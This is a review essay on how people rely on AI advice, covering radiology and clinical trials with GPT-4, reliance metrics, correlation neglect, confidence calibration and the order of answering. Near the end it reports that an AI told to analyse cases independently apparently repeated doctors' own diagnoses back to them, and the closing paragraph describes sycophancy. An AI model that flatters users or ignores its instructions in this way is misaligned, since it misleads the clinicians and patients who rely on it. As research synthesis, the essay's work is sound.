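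Whether the person and the AI make different mistakes could partly explain why such pairs succeed and others fail. Errors are *correlated* when two judges make them on the same cases more often than they would by chance. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* proves, within a mathematical model, that once the correlation passes a certain level, no way of combining the two judgements can beat the better one. A hospital that wants synergy may therefore gain more from an AI that errs on different scans than its radiologists do than from a slightly more accurate one that errs on the same scans.

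### Radiologists with a more accurate adviser

A person and an AI that look at the same image are likely to make some of the same errors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines how 227 professional radiologists dealt with this when they read chest X-rays. The researchers independently varied whether a radiologist saw an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was and whether she saw the clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, while the AI had only the image. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

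The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the study, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored them. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

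Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading. Treating advice as independent can make a person worse off, but the researchers show mathematically that giving good advice too little weight only wastes some of its value.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to three to one. A radiologist who sees the shadow should be 75% sure that the patient has the disease. If the AI's estimate is also 75% and is based on the same shadow, it adds no new information, and she should stay at 75%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she triples the odds again to nine to one and becomes 90% sure. She might then order a treatment that a 75% chance would not have justified.

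Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Showing the radiologist the prediction was rarely best, although it would have been best for many more patients if radiologists had combined the information correctly. This arrangement also divides labour, but by case rather than by parts of a task. They calculated its benefits from their experiment and did not test it in a clinic, but other researchers have tested related arrangements in breast screening.

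### Doctors with a chatbot

Doctors who consult a chatbot have to ask for what they need, whereas the radiologists received a number from the AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work through written cases with their usual reference sources, either alone or alongside GPT-4. For each case, doctors gave up to three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group an answer came from, so the scores reflect the quality of the reasoning as well as whether the diagnosis was right.

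The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated benefit to doctors was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore rightly describes the trial as ruling out a large benefit but not a modest one. The estimate of GPT-4's lead over doctors without it is even less precise. It comes from three runs on six cases, and the lead could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

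GPT-4 also had help when it worked "alone", because the researchers gave it each complete case with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and nine of the 25 who had access to GPT-4 had used such a model once or never. The doctors may have asked poor questions, as many participants in the Oxford study did, or received good suggestions and rejected them. The trial did not test which of these happened. The gap later prompted *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of whether the doctor or the AI should go first.

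Much of the same team ran a second trial, this one on management, which means deciding what to do for a patient rather than what is wrong. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results, which were then published in a journal as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The 92 doctors each worked through up to five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, doctors without it 35.7% and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. These scores sound low because the scoring guide listed every answer an expert panel considered reasonable, and nobody would be expected to give them all.

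In this study, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone, which is augmentation without synergy. The confidence interval for the comparison with GPT-4 alone is wide enough that either could be ahead by as much as 7 points. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

Nobody has established why doctors gained so much more on management than on diagnosis. The trials differed in their doctors, cases and scoring, and the scoring may be part of the reason. In the management trial, doctors earned points for each reasonable answer and lost none for wrong ones, so they could add the chatbot's suggestions to their own without working out which were right. They could do this less in the diagnosis trial, where they could list only three candidates and had to choose one. If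 so, the management trial shows that GPT-4 reminded doctors of things they would have missed, but it is little evidence of whether they could tell its good advice from its bad.

### Should the stronger party decide alone?

One reading of this evidence is that an organisation should find out whether the person or the AI does better alone, then let that one decide. Where the AI was stronger in the 2024 meta-analysis, involving a person lowered performance by more than half a standard deviation on average. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should not put people into AI workflows "as a compliance gesture". People would instead set the task, handle exceptions and evaluate results, and the rest would be openly automated. The paper also cautions that the 2024 evidence mostly predates the leading language models. *AutoAnalysis* has since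 found an overall loss with generative AI too, which weakens that caveat.

It is hard for a hospital to know in advance whether the person or the AI will decide better, which a meta-analysis can establish only from the results. In the X-ray experiment, about 50 of the 227 radiologists were more accurate than the AI, so a rule based on the average radiologist would have given the AI decisions that these radiologists made more accurately. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that some cases were better assigned to the radiologist and others to the AI.

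"AI alone" can include a good deal of human work. Goh and colleagues warn against using GPT-4's 92% to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case. The result is better evidence for letting GPT-4 analyse a case that a doctor has written up than for letting it replace the doctor.

On an opposing reading, average accuracy leaves out much of what people contribute, including the prevention of rare but severe errors. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say it may be worth keeping a person alongside a more accurate AI for this reason. That is reasonable in principle, since a person who adds several minor errors for each disaster averted can still reduce total harm. But the experiments hardly test whether people avert disasters. If an AI makes a severe error once in 1,000 cases, the 400 cases scored in the management trial would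 probably contain none.

Graders in that trial judged that 7.7% of answers from doctors with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% from doctors without it. This is mildly reassuring about giving doctors GPT-4, but it does not show how many of its dangerous suggestions they caught. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, which gives some reason to doubt that doctors reliably catch such suggestions. A hospital that keeps a doctor in the process to catch severe errors needs evidence that doctors catch those errors in particular.

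People may also be better than AI at unfamiliar cases. Margondai and colleagues argue that they still are, but rely largely on benchmark results from 2023 to 2025 and concede that several of the gaps between people and AI narrowed or closed while they were writing. The trials with doctors offer little evidence on this, since Goh and colleagues deliberately left out exceedingly rare conditions. A case that is unfamiliar to the AI may be just as unfamiliar to the doctor, so an organisation cannot assume that handing unusual cases to people will improve the result.

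There is better evidence that people hold useful information that the AI lacks. Radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI in that experiment never saw. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule found by chance on a hospital patient's scan. An immediate biopsy may be right for someone who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be better for someone with a limited life expectancy. A doctor who knows the patient can tell these situations apart. The management trial did not test this advantage, because GPT-4 read the same written cases as the doctors.

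This advantage could shrink if hospitals gave their AI systems the same records, although Agarwal and colleagues note that logistics and privacy law make it hard to train AI on them. In their experiment, the history helped radiologists whether or not they could use the AI well, so a hospital could benefit from it by sending some patients to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. The advantage is therefore not enough reason to have a radiologist review every prediction.

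Accountability can be a reason to involve a person even if that person does not make decisions more accurate. A patient may want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, and the law may require one. Where it does, the AI cannot decide alone, so the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it. Both meta-analyses found that people do better with AI. But requiring a person to be responsible does not give them the ability to correct the AI. Green (2022), cited by Margondai and colleagues, surveyed 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies require and that the policies can create a false sense of security. A doctor who signs off decisions she has no realistic way to improve would take the blame for the AI's errors without making patients safer.

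## Why do people trust AI too much or too little?

Overreliance and underreliance require opposite corrections, but both can produce the same final accuracy score. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the AI.

### Two rates instead of one score

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) have people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They count only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree, because when the two agree nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. They then calculate two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the advice when they were wrong and it was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Both rates equal 1 for someone who always ends up with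 the better of the two answers.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether there is a tumour on 40 scans. The AI is right about 30 of them, and she switches to its answer on 21 of those, a rate of 0.70. She is right about the other 10 and keeps her answer on 4, a rate of 0.40. Compared with her first answers, she has gained 21 right decisions and lost 6, a net gain of 15. A hospital that looked only at the net gain would overlook the six patients she had diagnosed correctly before the AI changed her mind. It would also overlook that accepting the AI's answer every time would have given her a net gain of 20.

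People can become more likely to accept right advice and, at the same time, less likely to resist wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people whose explanations only highlighted features of the case. But they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI without making them better at judging its advice.

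Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 199 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw the advice without an explanation switched to correct advice in 29.6% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.9%. The researchers conclude that people could often recognise wrong advice but relied too little on correct advice.

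The participants mostly kept their first answer and showed little sign of being able to tell good advice from bad. They resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time and switched to it 28.1% of the time, about as often as they switched when the advice was right. Their accuracy was 55.5% before they saw the advice and 53.9% afterwards.

Whether the participants underrelied on the AI depends on the standard. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes *outcome-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Judged by outcome, participants underrelied in about 70% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. Judged by strategy, they hardly underrelied, because they were right slightly more often than the AI on these reviews. They had no way to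 know that, though, and someone who correctly guessed the AI's usual accuracy would have had good reason to follow it.

Both standards require researchers to observe what people do. Asking people how much they rely on an AI is easier, but their answers are a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the AI more followed its advice more often, but differences in their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. But 20 of the 22 studies of observed behaviour that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, who may judge advice quite differently from an experienced radiologist.

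### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

A person can follow an AI about as often as she should and still follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the problem of following an AI too often or too rarely from the problem of following it in the wrong cases. It defines a person's reliance level as how often she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. It also compares her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

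In the earlier example, suppose the scans contain enough information to settle all 40 disagreements, so the ideal decision-maker gets all 40 right. The radiologist followed the AI on 27 scans, correctly on 21 and wrongly on 6. If she had followed it on the best 27, she would have been right on 37 of the 40. The three remaining errors are her *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too seldom. She was actually right on only 25. The other 12 errors are her *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI on the wrong scans. Urging her to trust the AI more would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

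Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

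The size of that loss is uncertain. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker can exploit every pattern in the data, including those that arose by chance, which makes real people look worse by comparison. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious analysis. "Too much trust" was therefore probably the wrong description of what happened in that experiment, even though participants accepted wrong advice.

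### What people do with wrong advice

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison with readers working without AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made such a comparison in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Each participant answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always reply "I don't know".

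The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often AI gives it. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with AI, according to IBM's news site, IBM Think. The site also reports that the paper has not yet passed peer review.

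In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next two experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Participants | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
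|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 812 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 843 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 843 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Without money at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, so an AI's advice can affect people this way even when they don't seek it out. Search engines present advice in much the same way when they place an AI-generated summary above their results.

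Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the confidence people need before they are willing to answer, but their data allow a simpler explanation. With money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded 50%. If the confidence ratings work roughly like percentages, participants with AI made a mistake in believing it but behaved sensibly given that belief.

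That belief might have helped them elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. Deferring to one of these models could therefore have raised accuracy. The experiments are strong evidence that people will accept plausible answers they cannot check, but weaker evidence that people accept them more readily than their experience of AI would justify.

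Other experiments found that people also follow wrong advice on tasks where they can check it against something. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to see correct, misleading or no AI explanations. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them. The students were not reliably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so asking them which cases to recheck would not have helped much.

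### Why people accept wrong answers

The most obvious reason people trust AI too much is that accepting an answer takes less work than checking it. A survey by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Margondai and colleagues, asked 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. This fits the explanation, but confidence may have been highest on easy tasks that needed little thought.

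The film experiments provide a more direct test, because people should work harder when errors cost them money. With money at stake, participants consulted the AI less often. In the two experiments where the AI gave advice only on request, they sought it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, down from 5.44, and 4.53, down from 5.27. They also answered more questions correctly, but still far fewer than participants without AI. Since a few cents reduced the deference, some of it was a choice.

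Even so, these experiments cannot show how much of the deference came from participants trying to save effort. Participants could check the AI only against their memories, and people can't remember a film better by trying harder. In the larger experiment, money made no difference to accuracy among participants without AI. More effort might help a radiologist more, because she can examine the image again.

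*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. If it affects these decisions, people who see the AI's answer first should stay close to it, and people who answer first should stay close to their own. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in another of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, either seeing the AI's prediction along with the case or making their own prediction first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

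Guo and colleagues caution that the best achievable results differed between the two groups, so one group may have used the AI better than the other even though their accuracy was similar. Anchoring could also explain why participants in the hotel review experiment, who had already answered, mostly kept their answers. But that experiment used a different task and AI, and people have other reasons to defend an answer they have just given. The evidence that anchoring is a main cause of overreliance on AI is therefore fairly weak.

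A third explanation, from Shaw and Nave (2026) at the Wharton School, is *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* adds a System 3, which is reasoning that takes place in an AI.

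Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The AI was wrong half the time. When it was wrong, people who consulted it became less accurate but more confident, and neither time pressure nor payment for right answers eliminated the effect. Shaw and Nave also found that people were more likely to surrender their judgment to the AI if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

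"Cognitive surrender" describes this behaviour well, but it may not explain it. If researchers infer surrender from people adopting wrong answers, they cannot then use surrender to explain why people adopted them. They need a separate measure of scrutiny, such as how long people looked at each case, which the eye-tracking study of mammography readers recorded. The personality differences help too, but they also fit the saved-effort explanation, because people who dislike effortful thinking would be the most likely to avoid checking.

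Checking an AI's answers very little can also be reasonable. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), a news report on the experiments, quotes the researchers' view that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Few people recheck a calculator's answers, for example. An AI that is wrong half the time needs more checking than that, but participants may have judged it by their experience of more accurate ones.

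### When agreement counts twice

Besides giving up their own judgement, as in the explanations so far, people can keep it and misread what the AI adds. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated an AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. Economists call this *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when it does harm.

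The model treats evidence as a pool of separate clues. The AI has some of these clues and the person has some. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared clues twice. A strong AI provides enough new clues to outweigh this error, but the person would do better without a weak AI that mostly repeats what they already know.

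*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to people who give the AI more or less weight than it deserves. If a person ignores the overlap entirely and gives the AI full weight, a weak AI can do harm once the overlap exceeds one half. For example, if she is right 76% of the time alone and the overlap is 90%, the paper's formula implies that the AI lowers her accuracy unless it is right at least 74% of the time. Giving the AI less weight reduces the double-counting, so some distrust helps protect her accuracy in this situation.

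However, the formula implies that she can lose at most about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone, whatever the strength of the AI and the degree of overlap. This kind of correlation neglect is therefore much too weak to explain the drops in the film experiments.

Double-counting can distort the radiologist's confidence more than her answer. In the earlier X-ray example, it raised her estimate from 75% to 90% without changing her answer to "is the disease present?" Schemmer and colleagues' two rates would not include this error, because they leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree.

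*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. This would make errors especially hard to catch when the person and the AI are both wrong for the same reason, because nothing prompts the person to look again.

### Why people set aside right answers

Kong and colleagues also tested their model on data from *ChatBench*, an experiment in which people answered exam questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. They used 2,199 cases in which a participant first answered alone and stated their confidence, and the AI then recommended a definite answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help, but Kong and colleagues estimate that participants gave the AI's advice only about 28% of the weight it deserved.

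The estimated weight, 0.285, multiplies the logarithm of the odds. If an AI is 95% likely to be right, the odds are 19 to 1. Raising 19 to the power 0.285 gives odds of about 2.3 to 1, so participants treated the AI as if it were only about 70% likely to be right.

When the AI was strong, participants relied on it too little. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the participant's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the participants. The participants could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, which the rule could not do.

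The estimated weight probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's reliability on each question by having it answer up to 50 times, but participants saw one conversation and didn't have those results. Some of their apparent distrust may be uncertainty about whether the AI could answer the question.

The data are less informative about correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues reject the extreme case in which people completely ignore the overlap between their own clues and the AI's. But the estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so participants had few shared clues to count twice. These results do not contradict the finding that radiologists neglected correlation, because a radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray probably share far more evidence.

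Mistakes can make underreliance worse. *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a report from the research centre TRR 318 at Paderborn University, describes an experiment in which an AI's advice deteriorated and later improved. Participants noticed the errors and trusted the AI less, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved. Some caution after a run of errors is sensible, because the AI might fail again. But caution becomes harmful if people keep ignoring good advice long after the problem has gone, which could easily happen when a hospital replaces a poor system with a better one under the same name.

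Trust may also depend on the kind of decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective. Personal and moral questions may have no agreed right answer. In those cases, neither the two rates nor the comparison with an ideal decision-maker can show whether that reluctance is a mistake.

Overreliance and underreliance can come from the same habit. Suppose someone always gives AI advice the weight that Kong and colleagues estimated, and she is choosing between two possible answers. If she has no idea which is right, she has nothing to weigh against the advice, so she will follow any AI she thinks is better than a coin toss. If she is 75% sure of her own answer, she will switch only when the AI is more than about 98% likely to be right, although she should switch at anything above 75%. Most people are close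 to the first position on the film questions, and an experienced specialist is often in the second. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the one set of exam questions behind the estimate, but it fits the contrast between participants who accepted almost anything about a half-remembered film and clinicians who kept wrong diagnoses despite correct advice.

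## What helps people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong?

Telling people to trust an AI more leads them to reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones, and telling them to trust it less has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, people need some indication of whether a particular answer is likely to be right.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

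An AI could give that indication by stating how confident it is. An AI is well *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It has good *discrimination* if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 66% of scans and reports 66% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the radiologist decide which scans to recheck. Another AI might report 99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, yet a radiologist who knew this pattern could spot all its errors.

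Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Developers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the confidence scores. Rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank, so better discrimination usually requires changes to the model or its training.

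In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much discrimination matters when accuracy stays the same. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. Participants answered, rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. Each participant worked with one of five AIs.

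| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Participants before advice | Participants after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

When the AI's confidence gave no indication of whether it was right, participants did about as well as the AI alone. With an equally accurate AI whose confidence best distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, they did 12 points better than the AI alone. The AI in the last row was the least accurate of the five and no more accurate than unaided people, but participants did better with it than with three of the others.

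If an AI's confidence perfectly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, a participant could take its answer on the 66% of trials where it was right and keep her own on the other 34%. If she was right on 53% of those, her accuracy would be 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.84, so the participants who reached 0.78 used the signal well. But the gain depends on how often she is right when the AI is wrong. If that were only 10% of the time, she would gain 3 points over the AI instead of 18. This could easily happen with a blurred scan, which the radiologist and the AI may both misread. Radiologists would also take longer to learn what the AI's confidence means, because they seldom find out within seconds whether it was right, as these participants did.

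Current language models distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the dot experiment, participants scored 3 points above the AI's own accuracy when its AUC was 0.76 and 7 points above when it was 0.89. These gains are useful but modest.

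A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones this well could instead decline to answer when it is unsure, but it would then withhold many right answers. The same paper estimates that cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would then give fewer than 38 right answers instead of 75, along with about two wrong ones. Most leading models rarely decline. Stating doubt alongside the answer avoids this loss, but it helps only if readers notice the doubt and can act on it.

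Chatbot users normally see prose rather than a confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence reaches its readers. They calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants, who could not see this confidence, read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. The text therefore conveyed little of the available information about which answers were wrong.

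On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of these right. Readers who were used to better performance may have overestimated the models more than they would in ordinary use.

In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

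However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects and gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had learned when to doubt the model but could not come up with better answers themselves. A hospital that displays an AI's confidence should therefore also decide what staff do when confidence is low, such as ordering another test or asking a colleague.

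### Explanations that give people something to check

An explanation could help in a similar way if bad answers came with visibly bad reasons. Research from before chatbots became common gave little support for this idea. Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose law-test experiment Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped when they made the answer easier to check. For example, if an AI says that a contract allows early termination and cites clause 14, a lawyer can read that clause, whereas a general paragraph about termination rights saves her no work.

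Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) with short ones (24 to 34 words) and with bare statements of the answer and how sure the model was. Length alone made readers more confident in the answers, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

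The 2026 experiments by Teng and colleagues and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also gave little sign that explanations help people judge an AI's advice.

*AutoAnalysis*, the large meta-analysis of generative AI, seems to conflict with these results, since it found more augmentation in experiments where the AI gave explanations. Both could be true, because if an AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will raise their average accuracy, even if they also accept more of its errors.

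### Who should answer first?

Confidence displays and explanations work only if people think about them. *Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, most simply by asking for their own answer first. Someone who has already committed to an answer will notice when the AI disagrees, which gives them a reason to look again. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

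Answering first can also make people stubborn, as it may have done in the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. Which effect matters more depends on how good the AI is compared with the person.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders with 70 US doctors. They instructed GPT-4 at length to act as a diagnostic partner. One group of 27 doctors pasted a written case into the system and read its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first worked through the case with their usual reference sources, then pasted in both the case and their answers. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently, then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

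| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Doctors who enjoyed using the system | 96% | 98% |
| Doctors who would use it in their daily work | 96% | 95% |

Doctors using only their usual sources averaged 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher than doctors who went first themselves, but this difference could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

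Answering first took these doctors 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference rose to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Nearly all the doctors liked both versions, whereas Buçinca and colleagues recorded poor ratings, but doctors who volunteer for a study of AI probably like AI more than most.

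These results give only limited support for letting the AI go first, because the AI in this trial was stronger than the doctors. Any arrangement that led them to follow it more closely would have raised their scores, whether or not they became better at judging its advice. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial is weak evidence about which order would protect patients from an AI's errors. Among the doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. A hospital would need to know how serious the declines were in that 8%.

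The comparison with doctors working without AI also needs care. The 75% comes from the first answers of doctors in the doctor-first group, so some of their later improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to the collaborative design because an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, with the same cases and scoring, found no clear benefit from an ordinary chatbot. That is plausible, but the trials differed in other ways. About a third of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Doctors in the later trial also pasted in the whole case, so the AI's advice did not depend on how well they asked for it.

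The AI in the trial was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers, but it apparently did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The researchers made this comparison after the trial and on a small sample. A doctor who receives her own diagnoses back as a second opinion may take the agreement as confirmation, although the AI has added nothing. Designers can easily guard against this by having the software obtain the AI's analysis in a separate conversation before it passes on the doctor's answer.

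### Questions, doubt and flattery

An AI can also help people rely on it appropriately by asking for facts it lacks. The doctors in the trial supplied complete written cases, but patients rarely do. There is little evidence on how well this works. In the small study by Hua and colleagues, an instruction to ask before advising stopped the premature advice, but two of the three models still did not ask the decisive question first.

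How an AI responds to disagreement also matters, because users often test an answer by challenging it. During the trial, the AI described a patient as having a fever, and one doctor pointed out that the patient's temperature was only 99.6 °F. The AI correctly agreed at once. But if a model also gives way when users are wrong, they can't tell from its agreement whether they are right. Giving way to please the user is one form of sycophancy.

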